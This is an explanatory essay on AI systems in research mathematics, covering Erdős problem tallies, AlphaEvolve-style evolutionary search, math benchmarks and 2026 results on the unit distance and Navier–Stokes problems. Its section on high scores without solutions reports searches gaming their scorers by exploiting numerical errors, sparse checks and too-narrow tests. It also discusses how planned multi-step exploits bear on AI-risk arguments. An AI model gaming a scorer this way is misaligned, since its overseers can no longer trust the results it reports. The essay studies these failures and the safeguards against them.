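Tao started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to the problems. Scientific American reported that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old solutions. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. When Jiang and colleagues consulted the wiki on 4 September, its latest data were from 30 June. They counted problems and entries separately because the same problem can appear in several rows.

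Bloom's totals are more recent but don't show how many of the problems AI solved. His site listed 483 solved problems when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, and 565 solved and 652 open when Quanta Magazine published its article that summer. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems had much effect, 111 problems changed from open to solved. Some of those changes also came from rediscovered proofs, so even that figure overstates how much new mathematics people were producing.

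None of these totals can serve as a success rate, because a hobbyist who tries fifty problems and solves one has little reason to report the forty-nine failures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers a wider collection of problems that AI helped to resolve and has the same limitation. It includes a problem in its closer analysis only if a paper reports a full solution, and it treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count.

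The totals also omit the work of checking wrong answers. In DeepMind's first study, people graded 200 answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Bloom says that people without the background to check their results now post 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read or will read.

Any count goes out of date quickly, too. All 68 problems in the test by Adamczewski and Bloom were open in August 2026, but Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 that people or machines have solved since. AI's share of new solutions will also grow, even if the systems get no better, as more mathematicians stop trying to solve Erdős problems. Alon, who has solved a few dozen of them, has already stopped.

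## How does evolutionary program search improve open bounds, and does it plan?

Evolutionary program search uses language models to look for mathematical objects rather than proofs, which make up most of the Erdős results. A model rewrites programs, a scorer grades them, and the system keeps the best ones for further rewriting. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has broken several published records, though its basic design doesn't require any component to work out in advance how to reach one.

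### Records that one example can break

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In the plane, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the answer is 12, and mathematicians know the exact number in only a few higher dimensions. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) puts the number for 11 dimensions between 604 and 868.

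Finding an arrangement of 604 balls proves the lower bound, and a computer can check the arrangement by measuring distances. The upper bound needs an argument about every possible arrangement, so a search for examples can't improve it.

If the scorer returned only "valid" or "invalid", the search could not measure its progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, therefore had AlphaEvolve reduce the total overlap between balls. Each ball has radius 1 and touches a central ball of the same size, so its centre is at distance 2 from the central ball's centre. Any two outer balls whose centres are a distance *d* less than 2 apart add 2 − *d* to the penalty. For example, when seven circles are evenly spaced around one in the plane, neighbouring centres are about 1.736 apart, so each of the seven neighbouring pairs adds 0.264, for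 a total of 1.85. No arrangement of seven has a lower total, whereas six circles can reach zero.

In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had to place 593 balls, which form 175,528 pairs. Because computers round their numbers, the penalty may never reach exactly zero, but once it fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

### The loop, step by step

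AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023 that found record-sized cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of outputs from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and thousands of outputs from a stronger model are enough. The loop runs as follows:

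1. A person describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and a scorer.
2. The system picks some of the better programs from its stored population and puts them in a prompt, along with any expert advice.
3. The language model writes altered versions of these programs.
4. The scorer runs each new program for a fixed time and gives it a number.
5. The higher-scoring programs join the population, and the loop returns to step 2.

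If the system kept only the top few programs, they might soon all be alike. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to preserve variety. The system can evolve several groups separately, or it can use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Like novelty search, MAP-Elites protects unusual candidates, but each candidate must still score well among its own kind.

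Searching through programs has an advantage over changing the object directly because many of the best mathematical objects are highly regular, so a short program can describe them, while the countless mediocre ones may have no short description. But calling a language model takes far longer than making a direct change, such as moving one ball.

Georgiev and colleagues got around this by evolving programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. A single call to the model can therefore produce a program that examines millions of candidates. The highest-scoring programs tend to explore widely early on and make fine adjustments later. This shift arises because each program only has to improve on the object it receives, even though the sequence looks like a strategy with an opening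 and an endgame.

### From 592 to 604

Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 582, where it had stood for about 40 years, to 592. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that he also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14, both still in Cohn and Li's table. AlphaEvolve later raised the bound in dimension 11 to 593.

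The next improvement came from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, see one another's best results and discuss them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes how the agents reached 594. For a long time, several agents made small improvements to arrangements with a penalty near 0.156. Then one submitted a quite different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119, and others refined it. Another agent replaced the score with an easier formula and cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most of the inner products, which measure the angles between balls, were almost whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement.

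The website's operators had agents extend the result. They reached 600 balls fairly easily, and an agent found that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 balls had 496 balls in common. This suggested a hidden algebraic structure, and a search through a larger family of such structures produced an arrangement of 604 balls.

The table compares some of AlphaEvolve's results with earlier records and with the best results on EinsteinArena. The autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself.

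| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | EinsteinArena, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.50286 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9016 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380871 |
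| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | No improvement |

Other groups have built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes a similar system that easily reached the then-known record of 840 for the kissing number in dimension 12 but could not improve it. Cohn and Li now list 841, which they credit to Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun.

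### Sixty-seven problems and the people who set them up

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved it in several and fell short in others. Preparing each problem took up to a few hours on average, which made it practical to try so many.

Expert help had a large effect, as in the problem of difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n, and the goal is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. For example, the four numbers in {0, 1, 4, 6} cover 1 to 6, which gives 16/6 = 2.667. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover 1 to 6,166, which gives 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a classical construction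 called Singer difference sets.

On the second autocorrelation problem, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962, but two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which calculate how a small change to the function affects the score. When the team then let AlphaEvolve run longer, it found within hours that gradient methods work well on this problem, and it eventually reached 0.961.

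Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. Much of that expertise goes into the scorer. In a problem about touching cylinders, counting the contacts worked less well than scoring the distances between cylinders, which shows small steps towards a contact. The designer of such a score has already judged which intermediate steps to reward, so part of the foresight comes from the designer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

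### High scores without solutions

The team first tried to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays large for every shift up to a certain size. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlap numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found an extremely irregular function that exploited errors in the scorer's area estimates to get an impossibly high score. The team would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths and bounded heights, which leave much less room for such errors.

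Georgiev and colleagues report other loopholes. Some scorers checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, so a function could violate it between them. Others used cheap language models whose answers were unreliable. On EinsteinArena, the kissing problem needed more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides, so the operators raised the scorer's precision to 80 digits.

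A search can also exploit a scorer that works correctly but tests too little. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs from a programming contest on tests that the search had not seen. On one problem, a program from the system ShinkaEvolve had improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while one from a rival system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

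Exploits like these are weak evidence of planning, because selection keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the model that wrote it intended to cheat. They also show that removing planning would not remove unwanted behaviour, which supports Yudkowsky's advice to look first at what a system accomplishes. But selection has trouble finding an exploit that needs several steps and scores nothing until the last step. A planner could find it by predicting the final reward, and the arguments about AI risk mostly concern schemes of that kind.

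### Does anything in the loop look ahead?

A planner has to predict results as well as evaluate them. AlphaEvolve's scorer evaluates a program only after it has run. The population stores past successes, and the selection rule compares scores. None of these parts predicts results, so any prediction must happen in the language model or in the programs it writes.

To look for signs of what the model contributes, Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems on 16 tasks, each run lasting 100 rounds, and classified every edit. The most common edit adjusted a constant. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise the score but were much rarer. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run exactly copied lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. On the mathematical tasks, the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting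 program, so most of the 100 rounds led to dead ends.

They also took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned only the constants with a standard method, using 24 trials per program. The tuned programs matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. On one problem, about placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is large, a full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. The later rounds of these runs therefore achieved little that a simple numerical search could not.

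These runs were much shorter than AlphaEvolve's. The repeated lines may be due to poor memory more than a lack of foresight, since even a person who plans well would repeat old mistakes if they could see only the latest draft of a program. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted.

Georgiev and colleagues' comparison of language models also suggests that extra attempts can make up for weaker edits on easy problems. On the first autocorrelation problem, the cheapest model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the most cost-effective way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheapest model never found the most elaborate constructions.

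The same problem provides the best evidence that the model's edits depend on more than past scores. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a two-dimensional grid with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The team then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions on that scale and eventually matched the known result. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from roughly 94,000 to 1,030,000.

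The hint would not have affected random mutation. The model may have used the stated target to reject approaches that could not reach it, which would be planning. Or the formula may have led it to recall a construction from its training data, since mathematicians had already published one of that size. This experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but one with a target that nobody had yet reached might.

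### The loop as an optimiser

A supporter of the consequentialism claim can reply that it is a mistake to look for a planner among the parts. The whole loop starts from simple programs, recovers from thousands of bad edits and reaches high scores. It is an outcome pump that people can redirect by writing a new scorer. It "wants" a high score in Soares's behaviorist sense. Unlike novelty search in a maze, it has produced new mathematics.

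The reply is right about the behaviour, but it makes the consequentialism claim less alarming, because the target is in a file that the user wrote and can read. Christiano's worry was about wants that people cannot control or test for. Still, the exploits show that a scorer can reward something its author did not intend.

Short plans may also occur inside the loop. A model might change one function because it predicts that the new version will work better with another. Some of the evolved programs use gradient methods, which estimate the effect of a small change before making it. These forecasts cover one edit or one numerical step, whereas Soares's argument concerns systems that keep returning to a long-term goal.

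Some newer systems choose their methods more deliberately. In *Climbing the SkyLadder*, Ganesh (2026) had an agent work on finding the fewest directions a Kochen–Specker set can have in three dimensions. These sets of directions matter in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Two earlier computer searches, each taking about 12,000 processor-hours, had shown that at least 24 directions are necessary. The agent solved smaller cases first, measured what was slowing the search, developed techniques to fix it and recorded the dead ends. Searching through a different kind of structure accounted for most of a 25,000-fold gain in speed on one case. The agent then proved, on a laptop, that at least 25 directions are necessary. Measuring a bottleneck before choosing a technique is planning in a modest sense, because the measurement is useful only for deciding what to do next. But Ganesh's protocol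 required the agent to work this way, so the approach came partly from its designer.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, likewise credit changes of representation for new kissing records in 19 different dimensions. In dimension 25, their system of agents moved an entire layer of 552 balls without changing the distances between them. This made room for one more ball, raising the record from 197,579 to 197,580. A program that moved one ball at a time would have had trouble finding this move, because moving any of the 552 alone might only create overlaps.

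### Where there is no score

All these searches need a person to define in advance what counts as better. Liu notes that systems like AlphaEvolve also search a narrow space that someone has fixed beforehand. A bound provides a natural score, but most theory building has none. No quick test can measure how much mathematics a new definition will clarify. A search could exploit a substitute score, such as the number of theorems that use the definition, just as it could exploit a faulty estimate of an area.

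Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were already within reach but needed the right combination of standard ideas. They do not recommend it for problems that require deep new insights. Even when a problem has a clear score, a person can still be needed to make sense of the resulting construction. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising example from complicated surfaces that another AI system, Deep Think, had difficulty analysing. AlphaEvolve's score depended only on the size of the set, so a simpler construction of the same size would not have scored higher. The team simplified the surfaces by hand, added ideas from probability and found a better construction that works in every dimension from three upwards, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao.

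## What do research-level benchmarks measure?

The people who ran AlphaEvolve chose its problems and could give it extra help when a search stalled. A benchmark fixes the problems and rules beforehand, so different AI systems face the same test. Three benchmarks, FrontierMath, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős, pose math problems at or near research level, but their results differ widely. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. A pre-release version of the model solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

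### Questions with a known answer

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Every model scored under 2% at the time, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. For Tier 4, which followed in July 2025, Epoch AI gathered several dozen mathematicians and asked each to bring a problem that tests a technique from their own research.

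Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length, run Python code and submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. It can use up to a million tokens but must submit once it reaches 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and nobody grades the reasoning, so a correct guess counts as much as an answer backed by a proof. For example, someone who adds up the first few odd numbers gets 1, 4, 9 and 16, and can guess that the first thousand add up to 1,000,000 without knowing why. Tier 4 problems are far harder than this, but a correct answer guessed from a pattern would still earn the point.

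A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model found a shortcut in the literature. longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work.

Scores rose quickly. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best model at 6.3% soon after launch, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48, or 31%, by January 2026. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% for the model of that name, which is 40 of the 41 problems in the current private set (97.6%).

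Changes to the test account for some of the rise. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens. In June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems because of errors, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. A correct answer earns no point if the answer key is wrong, and Digital Applied notes that all scores rose on the corrected version. Scores from before and after June are therefore not directly comparable.

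OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, but this access probably does not explain its models' success. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI did not have, compared with 25% of the 28 that it had. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI.

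Tier 4 problems fall between competition problems and lemmas from current research. Solving them takes specialist knowledge, but the person who wrote each problem already knows the answer and a technique that leads to it.

### Lemmas judged by referees

Solving First Proof's unpublished lemmas requires writing complete proofs in ordinary prose. In the first round, in February 2026, companies ran their own systems on all ten lemmas. Liu reports that experts judged about five solutions from OpenAI's internal model to be correct, and that most assessors accepted six from Aletheia. According to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. Outsiders could not tell how much of this advantage came from better models and how much from extra computing or human help.

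The organisers of the second round ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions in a double-blind process like a journal's, with two or three referees for each submission. The referees judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The two rounds do not show a trend, because the questions and the grading both changed.

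Unlike Tier 4's scoring, a referee can reject a lucky guess or notice that a proof repeats someone else's argument. But referees can disagree, and people must repeat this work for every new system. First Proof belongs to the second of the four grades of task, lemmas from current research.

### Open problems chosen in advance

Open problems have no known answers to check against, so solutions in Epoch AI's earlier benchmark of such problems must be objects that a program can test, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open questions require a general proof and can't be put in this form. Epoch AI estimated that 10–40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind.

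FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean instead. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can still succeed if the conjecture is false. Bloom had criticised using his whole catalogue as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this test, he chose only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, with no upper limit on difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) includes his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September 2026.

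The agent works without internet access, but it has Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can delegate work to subagents, save notes, keep a to-do list and check how much of its budget remains. It gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends when it finds a proof, spends $300 or works for 72 hours.

A separate program then checks the proof and rejects any submission that changes the statement, assumes the result or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial. These precautions guard against the sort of exploit that AlphaEvolve repeatedly found in its scorers.

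GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Problem 126 is to find how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. For {1, 2, 3, 4}, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log *n*. GPT-6 Astra raised this lower bound to a constant times √*n*. If we ignore the constants, the bound for a million numbers rises from about 14 primes to 1,000.

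Epoch AI also retried the problems with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five, adding problems 1, 548 and 571. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 25% total is not a benchmark score because the solvers did not work under the same limits.

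| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problems | Mathematicians' own research techniques | Lemmas from mathematicians' unpublished work | Open Erdős problems that Bloom selected |
| Check | A program compares the final answer | Expert referees read the proof | Lean checks every step |
| Help and budget | Python and up to a million tokens | Companies ran their own systems in round one; the organisers ran them in round two | Lean, Python and a library of papers; $300 and 72 hours |
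| First result | 6.3% (July 2025) | About 5 or 6 of 10 for the leading systems | 2 of 68 for the best model |
| Latest result | 97.6% (September 2026) | 7 of 10 passed for at least one system | 17 of 68 solved by anyone, with no common budget |
| Grade of task | Between a competition problem and a research lemma | Research lemma | Mostly famous open conjectures |

### From 98% to 3%

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores doesn't measure how much more planning an open problem needs, because the tests differ in several ways. Tier 4 problems have known solutions, and Bloom considered the Erdős problems especially hard. A Tier 4 answer may be a single number, while an Erdős solution has to be a complete formal proof.

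Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalising it, so Adamczewski and Bloom say that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

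GPT-6 Astra's two successes in 68 attempts were probably not luck, because it solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. Each of those ten solutions cost less than $300. It solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, and both solutions exceeded the benchmark's budget. A further 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

### What a fixed test adds

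In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Terence Tao listed four weaknesses of most evidence about AI and research mathematics. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out what the attempts cost and how much guidance mathematicians gave. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

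OpenAI's October release fixed only part of this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. OpenAI improved on most announcements by giving the number of attempts, but it published its prompts and compressed summaries of how the model worked for only ten of the results.

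Because Bloom chose his problems before the test, nobody could select them afterwards to suit what the AI had solved. The fixed budget also lets a reader estimate the cost per solution with failed attempts included. GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or roughly $10,000 each. Counting the additional attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, or at least $44,000 each. A list of successes would show only the cost of the successful attempts, which ranged from $47 to $1,384.

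The problems were selected in advance, but they aren't a representative sample of mathematics. Bloom describes his choice as very personal, and it favours topics that he and Erdős liked. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight might solve all seven and raise a model's score by ten percentage points, though Bloom thinks this is unlikely. Published solutions may also enter the training data of later models, and researchers would then have to compare those models on the remaining problems.

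### Looking for planning in the attempts

A score records whether the model solved a problem, but repeated attempts also provide a little evidence of how reliably it solves it. According to a first, superficial examination by Adamczewski and Bloom, the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. Soares includes reaching the same outcome by several routes in what he means by "wanting" in the behaviorist sense. However, every attempt began from the same statement, and nobody put new obstacles in the model's way. The routes may have differed because of chance or changes in the agent's settings.

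A model that writes out a plan in its reasoning on FrontierMath may only be following instructions, because the prompt strongly recommends starting with a high-level plan and revising it along the way. The agent in FrontierMath Erdős has a to-do list and subagents, but Adamczewski found that it solved no more conjectures in an earlier benchmark than an agent with minimal tools. The model may have been able to organise its work without a to-do list or subagents, or those conjectures may have needed little organisation.

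Epoch AI did not yet know GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the agent's budget meter used those of an older model and showed only about half of what the agent was spending. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. They say the model had paced its work according to the incorrect meter. This is only a small clue that the model planned, because pacing can involve forecasting how much work remains, but it can also follow from a simple rule such as trying fewer ideas when money is short.

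Epoch AI has published full transcripts of some attempts, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Unlike the score, a transcript could show why the model abandoned one approach and tried another.

### New ideas and new questions

Passing the Lean check doesn't show that a proof contains a new idea. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, illustrates the difficulty. It concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops, and says that any network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, where *k* is at most *n*. If *k* is 3, for example, more than *n*/2 links guarantee that two links share a point. GPT-6 Astra proved the general case by counting the same thing in two ways:

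1. Put the *n* points in some order, then choose a later point that has a link to the first. If the network has *m* links, there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this.
2. Show by induction that this number is at most *C* + (*k* − 2)*n*!. Here *C* counts the cases in which the points up to and including the chosen one contain a copy of the tree that starts at the first point.
3. If the network contains no copy, *C* is zero. Then 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, so *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Any network with more links must therefore contain the tree.

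Counting in two ways is a standard technique, and the inventive part was choosing what to count. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant, but they caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Experts have to compare a proof with earlier work to judge its novelty. Adamczewski and Bloom expect this to take some time for problem 571, whose solution Bloom considers the most difficult of the five.

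All three benchmarks also give the AI its question, so even perfect scores would be weak evidence that it can choose a good one. With the 68 Erdős problems, for example, Bloom decided which were worth solving. Solving them all would still be stronger evidence of research judgement than proving every lemma in First Proof, because the AI would have to find useful lemmas for itself.

The scoring can even penalise good judgement about what to prove. Mathematicians would often accept a proof that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, as the definitive result on it, because the proof explains why the conjecture is so hard. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. A model that chose to prove such an implication would get no credit for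 it on FrontierMath Erdős.

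## Who did the planning when AI solved famous open problems?

The most famous results of 2026 came from projects that each set their own rules, unlike benchmark scores. Human involvement ranged from giving the system only the question to steering it for days or weeks. If people did the planning, the result is not evidence that the machine can plan.

In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and in October the company released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

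### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős improved on this by keeping the grid and changing the distance. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, you get about 8*n* pairs. Some other distances give more pairs but need a larger grid, and the best choice gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The *C*/log log *n* term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1.

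According to OpenAI (2026), its model found arrangements that do exactly that, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that the exponent can be 1.014. The construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the whole numbers:

1. Treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. Some primes then split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives points at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices.
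2. Replace these numbers with a larger system, called a number field. Its degree measures how many dimensions its numbers need, and a suitable prime splits into more factors as the degree rises.
3. Keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow. The number of points is then at most *A*ᶠ and the number of unit distances at least *B*ᶠ, where *f* is half the degree and *B* is larger than *A*. The exponent is at least log *B* / log *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, it would be about 1.02.
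4. Use a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich to show that number fields with the right properties exist for larger and larger *f*.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified and assessed the proof. Sawin explains why people had probably missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. This gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree increase, but calls that a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. A solver who judged each approach by its early results would have given up on number fields, much as Lehman and Stanley's robots got stuck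 in dead ends near the exit when they were rewarded for getting close to it.

OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to the model, with no scaffold to guide its search. The model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial idea.

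The reasoning also contains at least one small forecast. The model used a type of field tower based on the number 3 and wrote that "nuisances" might arise with 2, but Alon and colleagues found that 2 was slightly simpler.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's solution shows that it can. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster without limit.

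OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff and agents shared the work:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set their newest model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can blow up.
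3. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
4. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received this help.

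That group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, and the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

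People moved the agents to the most promising problem, which is planning over outcomes. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff supplied a mathematical idea, and a scaffold could probably choose the problem by following a rule such as "work on the problem closest to the one you just solved".

### Where the method came from

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the broad strategy, which predates the run, to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite. Each layer also needs a smooth force, and in their earlier work the combined force was not smooth, so the result didn't meet the prize's conditions. The missing step was to build a sequence whose combined force stays smooth.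 The European Mathematical Society (2026) also describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been pursuing the same strategy with Alpöge and several AI models. After a year of mostly slow progress, they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force by 22 August. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this work and adopted the method. Live Science quotes him as calling the word "forced" "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach.

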